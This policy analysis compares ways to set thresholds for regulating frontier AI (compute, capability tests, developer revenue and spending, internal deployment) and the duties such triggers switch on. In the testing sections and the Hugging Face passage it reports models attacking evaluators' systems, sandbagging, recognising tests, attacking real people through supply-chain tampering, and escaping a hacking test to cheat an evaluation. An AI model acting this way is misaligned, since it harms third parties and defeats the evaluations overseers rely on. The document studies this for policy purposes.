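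Most researchers would use the term AGI for an AI that merely matches people, and some scholars and company leaders think such an AI already exists. On a natural reading of "a broad range", the ban could therefore cover assistants that people use every day. Sanders and Casar presumably don't intend that, since they propose only a pause for other advanced AI. But a developer facing prison would need to know whether the ban covered its product, and it couldn't tell from the definition.

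The reference to disempowering humanity describes the danger much better. It amounts to a threshold for one dangerous ability, but nobody can test for that ability directly. Evaluators would have to test for its components, such as breaking into computers, deceiving supervisors and resisting shutdown, and the law would have to specify how many of these a system must have to meet the threshold.

The bill's final wording may be tighter. The Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* called the bill "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that its sponsors had not yet released the full text.

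### How far the tests can be trusted

A capability threshold is only as reliable as the test used to measure it, and a model's score depends partly on how the test is run. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In November 2026, the model scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. If a law had set a threshold of 80 percent without specifying the setup, the model would have been below it with the first setup and above it with the second.

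Hobbhahn and colleagues would deal with this by prescribing the test procedure. For example, each model would answer the science questions three times, and the regulator would average the results. In the software tests, every model would get the same basic tools. This makes scores comparable, which is enough for ranking models. But it does not measure the most a model can do, and an attacker can use a better setup than the official one.

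A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model kept trying, and wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert, but AISI reports no damage. A score sheet would have recorded only a failure, although the attempt revealed something about the model's hacking that success on the intended task might not have. Cheating can also inflate scores, and AISI warns that its monitoring probably doesn't detect every attempt.

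Developers normally want high test scores, which help to sell a model, but a legal threshold that imposes costly duties above a certain score gives them a reason to want low ones. AISI found that models can deliberately underperform when told to, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). As of around the end of 2025, AISI had no evidence that they did so unprompted. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest hidden test questions and statistical checks, and a regulator could also compare the reported scores with the ones in the company's advertising.

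The newest models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test might behave differently when it believes the situation is real.

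The reverse can happen too. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with the software supply chain. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seemed to think nothing was real.

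When a model can tell that it is being tested, the results are less reliable evidence of how it will behave than of what it can do. If it writes working attack software, it has that ability, whether or not it knew about the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability or may have held back. Reaching a threshold for dangerous abilities is therefore better grounds for bringing a model under the law than falling short of it is for exempting one.

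Benchmarks also quickly stop being useful for comparing frontier models. When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but frontier models scored below 1 percent. The perfect score came eight months later. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. In 2025, they suspected that HumanEval, one of the four benchmarks in their formula, no longer distinguished between frontier models.

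Saturation makes a test useless for a relative threshold. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula, a model that answers everything correctly scores 4.90, and so does any better model, so the regulator could no longer tell which models are the most advanced. A saturated test still works when the threshold is a fixed level of dangerous ability. If every new model can help a novice make a pathogen, the test can no longer rank them, but it still correctly identifies each one as dangerous.

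### The case for testing anyway

Training compute is easy to measure accurately, but a compute threshold misses any dangerous model that falls below it. A capability test may be somewhat inaccurate, but it measures something relevant to the law's purpose. The student model in Case B took only 2×10^24 operations to train, so an official who counted operations would overlook it, but tests would show that it is nearly as capable as its teacher. Tests can also detect the improvements from new tools or longer reasoning in Case C, and the small specialized models that worried Newsom, provided that the evaluators look for the right ability.

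Governments can do this testing. By the end of 2025, AISI had spent two years studying the abilities of more than 30 frontier systems in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. The American order depends on the NSA being able to do something similar. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to evaluate models, but its small staff would need outside help to test dozens of them.

General benchmarks are the least valuable part of capability testing. They are cheap and help identify models that deserve a closer look, but like compute they are a proxy, since a high score in mathematics is not dangerous in itself. The argument for direct measurement properly applies to tests of specific dangerous abilities. These tests are expensive, exist for only some risks, and are little help in detecting hiring discrimination.

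Capability tests also require a model to test, so they cannot replace compute as a trigger before training begins. In Case D, where a developer keeps a powerful model inside its own company, officials can test the model only if they know it exists and the developer gives them access.

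## The developer as the trigger: revenue, spending and internal use

A law can cover an unreleased model without having to find it by regulating the company that built it. Officials may not know what a developer is running on its own computers, but they can find out that it exists, how much it earns and roughly how much it spends. California, New York and Illinois already use developers' size to decide which of them have the heaviest duties. The FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally.

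### The argument for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach. It proposes that a law on the most advanced AI should apply to companies based on facts about the companies themselves, such as their yearly spending on AI research. The law should then address each company's risky activities as a whole. Rules about models and uses would remain but play a smaller role. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

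The argument for using the developer as the trigger starts from the claim that many risks don't come from the properties of any single model. A developer might guard a secret training method so badly that a hostile state steals it and builds a powerful model of its own. The developer might also hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures. Models can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose a company has an excellent autonomous agent that has no secret information about pathogens, and a much weaker model trained on dangerous biological data. Both might pass separate tests, even though the agent could query the weaker model.

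Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore compare AI developers with banks rather than drug companies. Once a pill has left the factory, the manufacturer's later actions don't usually make it more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. American law approves drugs individually and supervises many banks and insurers as institutions. The bank comparison suits a company that runs its models on its own servers and keeps changing them. It fits open models less well, because the developer loses control of them once people download the weights, as a manufacturer does with a pill it has shipped.

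Models also change too quickly to make a stable legal target. Developers fine-tune them, combine them and add tools, so a law that requires a report on each new model often has no clear point at which to apply. Counting every small adjustment as a new model would require constant reporting, but a looser definition could leave an important change unreported. If the law applies to the company instead, officials can ask at regular intervals whether any of its models has developed a dangerous new ability.

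Compute thresholds raise similar questions. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, do the repeated operations count twice? If a covered model produces a more efficient design, does the law cover a smaller model built on that design? Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislatures could answer these questions, but different states might answer them differently. Frontier companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models do.

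A spending trigger also seems harder to evade than one based on compute or dangerous abilities. A developer can keep a model just below a compute threshold by choosing a favourable way to count, and a trigger based on dangerous abilities gives it a reason not to look for them. A developer could divide its costs among several companies so that none reaches the spending threshold, but banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways of treating related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so they expect any attempt to do this to be obvious.

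They are probably right about a company's overall size, but the exact amount it spends on AI development is open to dispute. Suppose a company buys $2 billion worth of chips and uses them 40 percent of the time for research and training and 60 percent to serve customers. Its spending on AI development is either $800 million or $2 billion, depending on how its accountants divide the cost. If the threshold were $1 billion, that choice would decide whether the law applied. This matters less for the largest developers, since a laboratory that spends $20 billion a year cannot get below $1 billion by dividing its costs differently. By contrast, several leading models are close enough to 10^26 operations for the counting method to matter.

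Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The work must have the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that can reason or adapt about as well as a typical human. This requirement is close to a definition of AGI, and it makes purpose part of the test again. Neither is much of a problem here, because a company can hardly spend $1 billion on general-purpose models without its aim being foreseeable.

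### The tests in California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53, in AGORA's copy, applies to a "frontier developer" once the developer starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in revenue. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same owner. A frontier developer with no income of its own is therefore large if it belongs to a retailer with revenue above $500 million.

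A start-up with no customers still owes California's basic duties if it trains a frontier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws apply a revenue test only to large developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the law too narrowly when it says that only developers with revenues of at least $500 million are covered.

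New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue figures. The final text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. An unreleased model might therefore fall under the law if staff use it in a Manhattan office. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

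Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). FPF describes the Illinois law as having the same structure, with a compute test for all frontier developers and an additional revenue test for large ones.

New York's legislators tried a spending test before adopting the revenue test. According to CSIS, an earlier version of the RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of at least $100 million, as well as distilled models that cost at least $5 million. A Michigan bill, House Bill 4668, still uses a spending test. The developer must have spent more than $5 million on computing for the model, and more than $100 million in the previous 12 months on computing for all its models.

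CSIS thinks the Michigan bill's drafters may have had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million but followed hundreds of experiments. The bill's test uses a developer's total annual spending, which includes such experiments. A developer that spent $110 million on research and then trained an excellent small model for $6 million would meet the test, even though training that model would take far fewer than 10^26 operations.

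The laws in force focus less on companies than Ball and Ramakrishnan would like. California's law covers a developer only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Even then, the developer's safety framework and reports on internal use concern only its frontier models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, for example, were reportedly below 10^26. If one Anthropic model is above the threshold, the company is a large frontier developer, but it still doesn't have to report on its internal use of the models below the threshold.

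Ball and Ramakrishnan see a related hybrid as a sensible intermediate step. The law would cover a company once it trained one very large model, and would then regulate the company's risky activities generally. The states have adopted this trigger, but most of the duties they impose still concern individual models.

### The FRONTIER Act's double condition

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill, also starts with developers of models above 10^26 operations, but sorts them by both revenue and spending. A "large" developer and its affiliates must have had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The 36-month period moves forward on the first day of each month. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company records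 it in its accounts.

Suppose a laboratory funded by investors has spent $3 billion over the three years and earned $10 million. Its spending is three times the bill's threshold for a large developer, but its revenue is a fifth of the revenue threshold. Because a developer must meet both thresholds, the laboratory does not count as a large developer.

The table compares this laboratory with three other invented developers, all of which have trained a model above 10^26 operations. Figures for the latest year are in brackets, and the last column applies Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test.

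| Developer | AI spending over three years | Revenue over three years | FRONTIER Act | California and New York | More than $1 billion spent last year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory | $3 billion ($1.5 billion) | $10 million ($8 million) | Not large | Not large | Yes |
| Growing start-up | $1.8 billion ($0.9 billion) | $300 million ($200 million) | Large | Not large | No |
| Industrial group | $400 million ($200 million) | $60 billion ($20 billion) | Not large | Large | No |
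| Established laboratory | $30 billion ($15 billion) | $4 billion ($2.5 billion) | Large, but not very large | Large | Yes |

The bill's treatment of the industrial group is defensible, since AI is a small part of its business. Its treatment of the research laboratory is much harder to justify. A revenue test protects small firms from costs they cannot afford, but a company that can spend $3 billion on AI can pay for a safety framework. Low revenue also doesn't show that the company's models are weak, because a developer that wanted to build superintelligence before selling anything might have the most capable model in the world and no customers.

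The bill's supporters could reply that the gap will usually be short. The laboratory would count as large at the next monthly check after earning just over $40 million more, which a popular product might bring in within weeks. But a company that keeps its models to itself could stay outside the category indefinitely.

The FRONTIER Act is still an improvement on the discussion draft that preceded it, the Great American AI Act. FPF notes that under the draft even an ordinary frontier developer had to have revenues above $50 million, so the research laboratory would have owed none of these duties, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it owes the basic ones.

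Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would drop the revenue test. The blueprint in its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. For catastrophic risks, spending seems a better test than revenue because it pays for the chips and researchers that make a model capable, while revenue mainly reflects how well the developer sells its products.

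The federal bill also defines affiliates carelessly. It mentions only companies that control one another, or have a common owner, "through an intermediary", whereas California's definition also includes direct control. If the bill is read literally, a subsidiary that a laboratory owns directly is not an affiliate, so the laboratory could move some of its spending there. A court might well reject that reading, but Congress could remove the doubt by copying California's wording.

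### Case D: the model that stays inside the company

Internal deployment means a developer makes a model available for use only within its own organization. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before releasing it. The paper also cites a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that companies' internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. The internal use that causes the most concern is automated research on AI.

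Suppose the developer in Case D finishes training its model in January. Its engineers use the model to write code and plan the next training run, and the company releases the model in July or not at all.

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has duties once it places the model on the market. On a narrow reading, those duties begin in July, or never if the company doesn't release the model. The exclusion in Article 3(63) for research and development before release supports this reading.

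Pistillo describes two arguments that the duties begin earlier. The first is that the Act's definition of the market covers supply for use in the course of a commercial activity, even without payment, and a developer's own business is a commercial activity. The second is that the European Commission's guidelines list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. Pistillo doubts, however, that internal use fits the ordinary meaning of that phrase.

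He finds another route, based on recital 97, more persuasive. Under that recital, a model should count as being on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. Engineers rarely use a bare model. The company builds it into an AI system with tools and access to the company's code. On this reading, the duties could begin in January if there is a link to the EU, such as staff in Dublin who use the system.

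The same recital exempts a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could rely on this exemption for a model that sorts its own invoices, but would have a weaker case for one that writes the code of its next product. The Act also has exceptions for scientific research and for testing before release. Pistillo concludes that the Act's application to internal deployment is still an open question.

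California's law avoids most of this argument. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a model above 10^26 operations, and a large developer must address the risks of internal use and report on them. But attaching the duties to the company is not sufficient by itself. California defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so any duty that begins with deployment still would not apply until July. The legislature therefore had to mention internal use separately. ARI would instead define deployment to include internal use.

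| Law and developer | Model released in July | Model never released |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, narrow reading | Duties begin in July | No duties |
| AI Act, Pistillo's preferred reading, with a link to the EU | Duties begin in January | Duties begin in January |
| California, large developer, model above 10^26 | Duties begin before January, during training | Duties begin before January, during training |
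| California, large developer, model below 10^26 | No duties for this model | No duties for this model |
| FRONTIER Act, research laboratory with $10 million in revenue, model above 10^26 | Incident reports from the start, a public report in July | Incident reports only |

The last row combines two gaps in the FRONTIER Act. Only large developers must regularly assess the risks of internal use, and a laboratory that sells nothing is unlikely to count as large. Under the bill, the government might therefore learn little about such a laboratory's best model until something went wrong.

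### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger company, OpenAI, was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its part five days later. The immediate consequences were limited.

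Stan reports that the intrusion involved two models, one of them OpenAI's flagship, that were trying to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally, and calls it the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

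The incident is good evidence that a law should apply before a model is released. The model chiefly responsible had no outside users, so a law that applied only from release would have come too late. Lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incident, whereas California's definition of a large frontier developer does not depend on whether a particular model is on sale.

It also supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that risk depends on how a company behaves. OpenAI was already measuring its models' ability to hack. The evaluation became dangerous because the company failed to contain the models, and a hacking test score would not have revealed that weakness.

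The incident doesn't help in choosing between size tests, because OpenAI is far above every revenue and spending threshold in these laws. California's law was already in force and didn't prevent the attack. If the research model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the state's rules on internal use would not have applied to it.

A law can cover the right company and still miss an event if it defines the event too narrowly. OpenAI, for example, may not have had to report the attack to California. The state counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if there is a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model.

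### Small but dangerous developers

The most serious weakness of a developer-based trigger is that it can miss a small company that builds something dangerous. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the computing for the small distilled model in Case B would cost about $1.4 million, roughly one seven-hundredth of the threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause. The company could also have no revenue.

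Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large developers might not be adequate if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They still think it would be necessary, because the largest companies would continue to create their own risks, such as more capable agents that deceive their developers. Somebody would also have to investigate what the newest systems could do.

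For everyone else, they admit that "we do not have any very good answer". They think a legislature could write separate rules for smaller firms if only a manageable number of them built the dangerous systems, but doubt that the number would stay manageable for long. Strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in defences for critical infrastructure, including defences that use the most advanced AI.

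This answer is stronger if dangerous abilities usually appear first at the largest companies, because the government would then have some warning before smaller developers caught up. It does not work for specialized biology models, which a small laboratory might develop before any large company does.

An earlier version of California's Senate Bill 53, quoted by CSIS, would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if they found that less wealthy developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The report would have proposed a way to manage the danger, but adding those developers to the "large" category would still have required a new law. The final act does not require this report. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.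 If a small developer trained a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover that developer, and people might already have downloaded the model by then.

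## What a trigger can switch on: disclosure, audit, approval and prohibition

The duty attached to a trigger can range from publishing a document to not building the model at all, and a heavier duty needs a more accurate trigger.

| Duty, from least to most restrictive | What the developer must do | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | California (in force), New York (from January 2027) |
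| Outside audit | Pay an auditor to check that it follows its framework | Illinois (signed in July 2026) |
| Independent verification | Let a licensed body judge whether its safeguards are good enough | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
| Government testing before release | Give officials early access to the model | Executive order of June 2026 (voluntary) |
| Emergency order | Stop or restrict a particular model for a limited time | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
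| Licensing | Get permission before training or release | None of these laws |
| Prohibition | Not build the model | The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar |

The order is only approximate. An emergency order that stops one model for three days could cost a company less than years of audits.

### When a duty is worth its cost

Suppose a duty costs c for each model it covers. A dangerous model would cause a loss L, and the duty would prevent a share r of that loss. If a covered model is dangerous with probability p, the expected benefit is p × r × L, so the duty pays for itself when

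p > c / (rL).

Let L be $1 billion, the amount of damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk. A disclosure duty that costs $1 million and prevents 1 percent of the loss is worthwhile if more than 10 percent of the covered models are dangerous. A delay that costs $100 million and prevents half of the loss is worthwhile if more than 20 percent are dangerous. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

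The trigger matters because it determines p, the share of covered models that are dangerous. Suppose a compute threshold covers 30 models, of which four are dangerous, so p is about 13 percent. Disclosure for all 30 would cost $30 million and prevent $40 million in losses. Delaying all 30 would cost $3 billion and prevent $2 billion in losses. If a capability test instead picked out five of the models, including all four dangerous ones, p would be 80 percent. Delaying those five would cost $500 million and still prevent $2 billion in losses.

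The result also depends heavily on L. If a dangerous model would cause $100 billion in damage, the two break-even points fall to 0.1 and 0.2 percent, and even a crude trigger could justify a long delay. Much of the disagreement over how strict AI laws should be is about the values of p and L.

The formula is incomplete. The developer pays for the duty, but strangers may suffer the loss. A delay also withholds a useful model from customers, so c is too low if it counts only the company's lost income. Disclosure may not prevent any harm by itself, but it may give officials the evidence they need to act later. And no sum of money adequately represents a loss that nobody could recover from, such as human extinction.

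### Publishing a safety framework

California, New York and Illinois have all built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank AEI. A framework includes promises by the developer, which might pledge, for example, not to release a model that helps novices make a pathogen until its safeguards withstand expert attack. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its framework.

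The FRONTIER Act would require large developers nationwide to have similar frameworks. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer must name the risk thresholds it uses, assess whether each frontier model reaches them, and explain how the results affect its decisions to release a model or use it internally. All frontier developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, compared with 15 days in California.

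Light duties like these do little damage if the trigger is wrong. They also produce information about how dangerous the models are, which a legislature needs before it can justify anything stricter. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, favours light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

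The main objection is that a company writes its own promises, so it can keep them and still be dangerous. In September 2026, ARI joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups in a letter to Senate leaders asking that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act partly does this. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them at least once a year. The bill lists the subjects these requirements must cover but doesn't specify how demanding they must be, so a lenient official could issue very weak ones. ARI would add a rule that the required margin of safety can never fall between reviews. This would guard against lobbying but could also preserve a requirement that turned out to be unnecessary.

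ARI would also have developers report how far they have automated their own AI research. They would file confidential figures every quarter and report any major change within four business days. The figures would include the share of computing power that AI systems use for autonomous research, and the share of their output that a human examines. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 experiments in a quarter and its staff check 200 of them, or 2 percent. If the agents run 100,000 the next quarter and the staff still check 200, the share falls to 0.2 percent. An official would see human oversight weakening before anything had gone wrong. A trigger based on the developer suits this duty because the figures describe a company's research rather than any one model.

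### Audits and licensed verifiers

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring an outside audit. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers everywhere to have one every year. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have access to the developer's records, staff and systems, but the developer could require the auditor to read sensitive documents on site. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

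An audit like this checks only whether the company follows its own framework. If the framework requires the company to test its models' hacking ability twice a year, the auditor can confirm that the tests took place, but the company has complied even if they were too easy to reveal anything.

For very large developers, the bill therefore adds independent verification organizations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license. A verifier would judge whether a developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, including for models the company uses only internally. It would work as follows:

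1. The verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended corrections.
3. The verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
4. The developer sends the government a response, including the verifier's opinion, within 30 days of receiving the original report.

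If the verifier concludes that new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, it must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

This procedure would give the government much more information than a published framework does, but it has several gaps. The bill penalizes a developer for failing to respond to recommendations but not for rejecting them, although the Commerce Department could write rules that make some corrections compulsory. The developer also chooses and hires its verifier, so a strict verifier might lose business to a lenient one. A verifier does have some reason to be careful, because it can lose its licence if the models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction.

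The legal standard of adequacy is weaker than it sounds, because safeguards are acceptable whenever a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and $10 billion in catastrophic losses. The model would pass even if another safeguard costing $100 million would halve the expected losses. The test compares having the model with not having it, but a regulator would usually want to know whether the next precaution is worth its cost. The department could correct this in its minimum requirements for assessments.

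The system also depends on a verification industry that hardly exists. The duty to hire a verifier starts at least a year after the department licenses the first one able to do the work, so it would never start if no suitable organization applied. ARI argues that there is no healthy market for verifiers today and that government examiners should do all the work at first. Later, each developer would face one examination by the government and one by a verifier of its choice. In the final phase, two verifiers would examine each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government.

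ARI's plan seems better suited to the early years, if Congress pays for enough examiners. It also addresses the conflict of interest more directly, by paying verifiers through a government-run fund and limiting how much of their income can come from one developer.

The two plans also differ on liability. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. That protection might persuade firms to enter a market where one mistake could bankrupt them. ARI accepts limited protection while the government is also examining the same risks, but would reduce it once public safety depends on the verifiers. ARI's approach is sounder, because a verifier that can neither be sued for carelessness nor easily replaced has little reason to assess models carefully.

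### Testing before release

Disclosure and audits let a company release its model without waiting for anyone. The June 2026 executive order on AI and hacking comes closer to control by providing for 30 days of government access before release, though participation is voluntary. Officials can test the model during that time, and owners of important systems may gain time to repair weaknesses that the model finds.

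A thirty-day wait is a significant cost if the company actually postpones its release. A model expected to earn $3 billion a year would forgo about $250 million during that time, though much of that revenue may be delayed rather than lost. The order's narrow trigger helps to justify the wait. It selects models by their measured hacking ability, so the government does not have to spend a month on every large model.

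It is less clear how voluntary the process is in practice. ARI writes in its blueprint that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI names no model and cites no source, so this is weak evidence that officials have turned the voluntary scheme into an approval system. Companies might well agree to a delay without being ordered to, because they fear losing government contracts.

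If the claim is true, the government is imposing one of the heaviest duties without a published trigger. A developer could not tell what would satisfy the officials, and nobody outside could tell whether the officials were holding back a dangerous model or punishing a political opponent. The FRONTIER Act would address this by making its emergency procedure the only legal way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any other attempt. But this rule would not stop an official from privately asking a company to wait, or the company from agreeing.

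### Emergency orders

An emergency order applies to a particular model that officials already have reason to fear. Because the trigger is evidence of danger, p should be much higher than it is across all models above a compute threshold.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination to issue a provisional order, which lapses after 45 days at the latest. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for further periods of up to 90 days by making new findings.

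A court could not normally review the order until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. In the example, the developer might lose almost six weeks before a judge considered whether the Secretary was right. ARI would involve a court much earlier.

| | FRONTIER Act | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The Secretary of Commerce | Senior officials named in the law |
| Length of the first order | Up to 45 days | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court to extend it |
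| Usual start of court review | After a final order | When the government asks for an extension |
| What a court considers | Whether the order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful | Whether there is substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm |
| If the danger continues | Final order of 90 days, renewable | The order continues while the court decides, but lapses after a fixed period without a ruling |

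ARI's version protects better against abuse, and it need not be much slower in a real emergency because the order takes effect immediately. The government has to ask a court for an extension within three days, but it doesn't have to win the case by then. The weakness is that the order lapses automatically, so a dangerous model could return to use if the evidence were highly technical and the court took too long to rule.

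*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article by the Bureau of AI, warns that current proposals leave their triggers undefined. The FRONTIER Act, for example, defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. On a literal reading, a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so the Secretary could declare an emergency over almost any model with seriously dangerous abilities. A court would probably read "imminent" more narrowly, but Congress could settle the matter by requiring evidence that severe harm is likely within a stated period, or before ordinary rules could prevent it.

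The bill treats copied models more carefully. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. This would include a small student model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. But the order binds only the original developer, companies connected to it, and people who knowingly act with them. It would not bind an unrelated company that trained the student in Case B, or one that downloaded and modified the open model in Case E. If the original model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the Secretary could not issue an order.

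Within those limits, the penalties are severe. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. The maximum penalty for breaking the bill's disclosure rules is $1 million a day. For a company with revenues of $5 billion a year, a month of disclosure penalties would come to at most 0.6 percent of annual revenue.

### Licensing and mandatory approval

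Under a licensing system, a developer may not proceed until the government agrees. The FRONTIER Act requires registration rather than a licence. A large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a statement about its ownership and contacts and paid a fee, but the bill gives officials no express power to reject a complete statement because a model is dangerous.

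The strongest argument for mandatory approval is that some mistakes cannot be reversed. Nobody can recall published weights, and a report filed 72 hours after an attack comes too late to prevent any deaths. Approval also puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows most about the model, so uncertainty about the model's safety counts against releasing it. Under an emergency power, by contrast, officials must discover the danger and build a case while the model is already in use.

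The main objection to requiring approval is that nobody has an agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe enough. Evaluations miss abilities, and models behave differently when there are signs that they are being tested. An official could therefore refuse a model on a guess, or approve one and reassure the public without much reason. A government could also use the power to refuse to favor friendly companies, and large developers can afford a long application process more easily than their smaller competitors.

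A shortage of staff is a less convincing objection, at least if the trigger is narrow. If each application takes six evaluators a month, 30 models a year would require 15 full-time evaluators, which a national government could easily hire. A threshold that covered 165 models a year would require about 83.

The right trigger also depends on when the company needs permission. Before training, officials can rely only on planned compute, the developer's record and its safety plans. This evidence could reasonably justify demanding strong security, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether a particular model will be dangerous. Before release, officials can test the model itself. Requiring approval at that stage is much easier to defend for models that have shown a specific dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, than for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

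But requiring approval only before release is too late for Case D, where the developer keeps a powerful model inside the company, as OpenAI did with the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. To cover such models, the law would have to require approval before wide internal use. It would also have to exempt small, isolated tests, because the developer needs them to gather evidence for its application.

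ARI proposes a compromise between audits and licensing. Each safety framework would have to state the conditions under which the developer must stop. If the developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or deployment would halt until they resolved the dispute. Most models could proceed without waiting for approval, but a serious doubt about a safeguard would stop a model just as a refused licence would.

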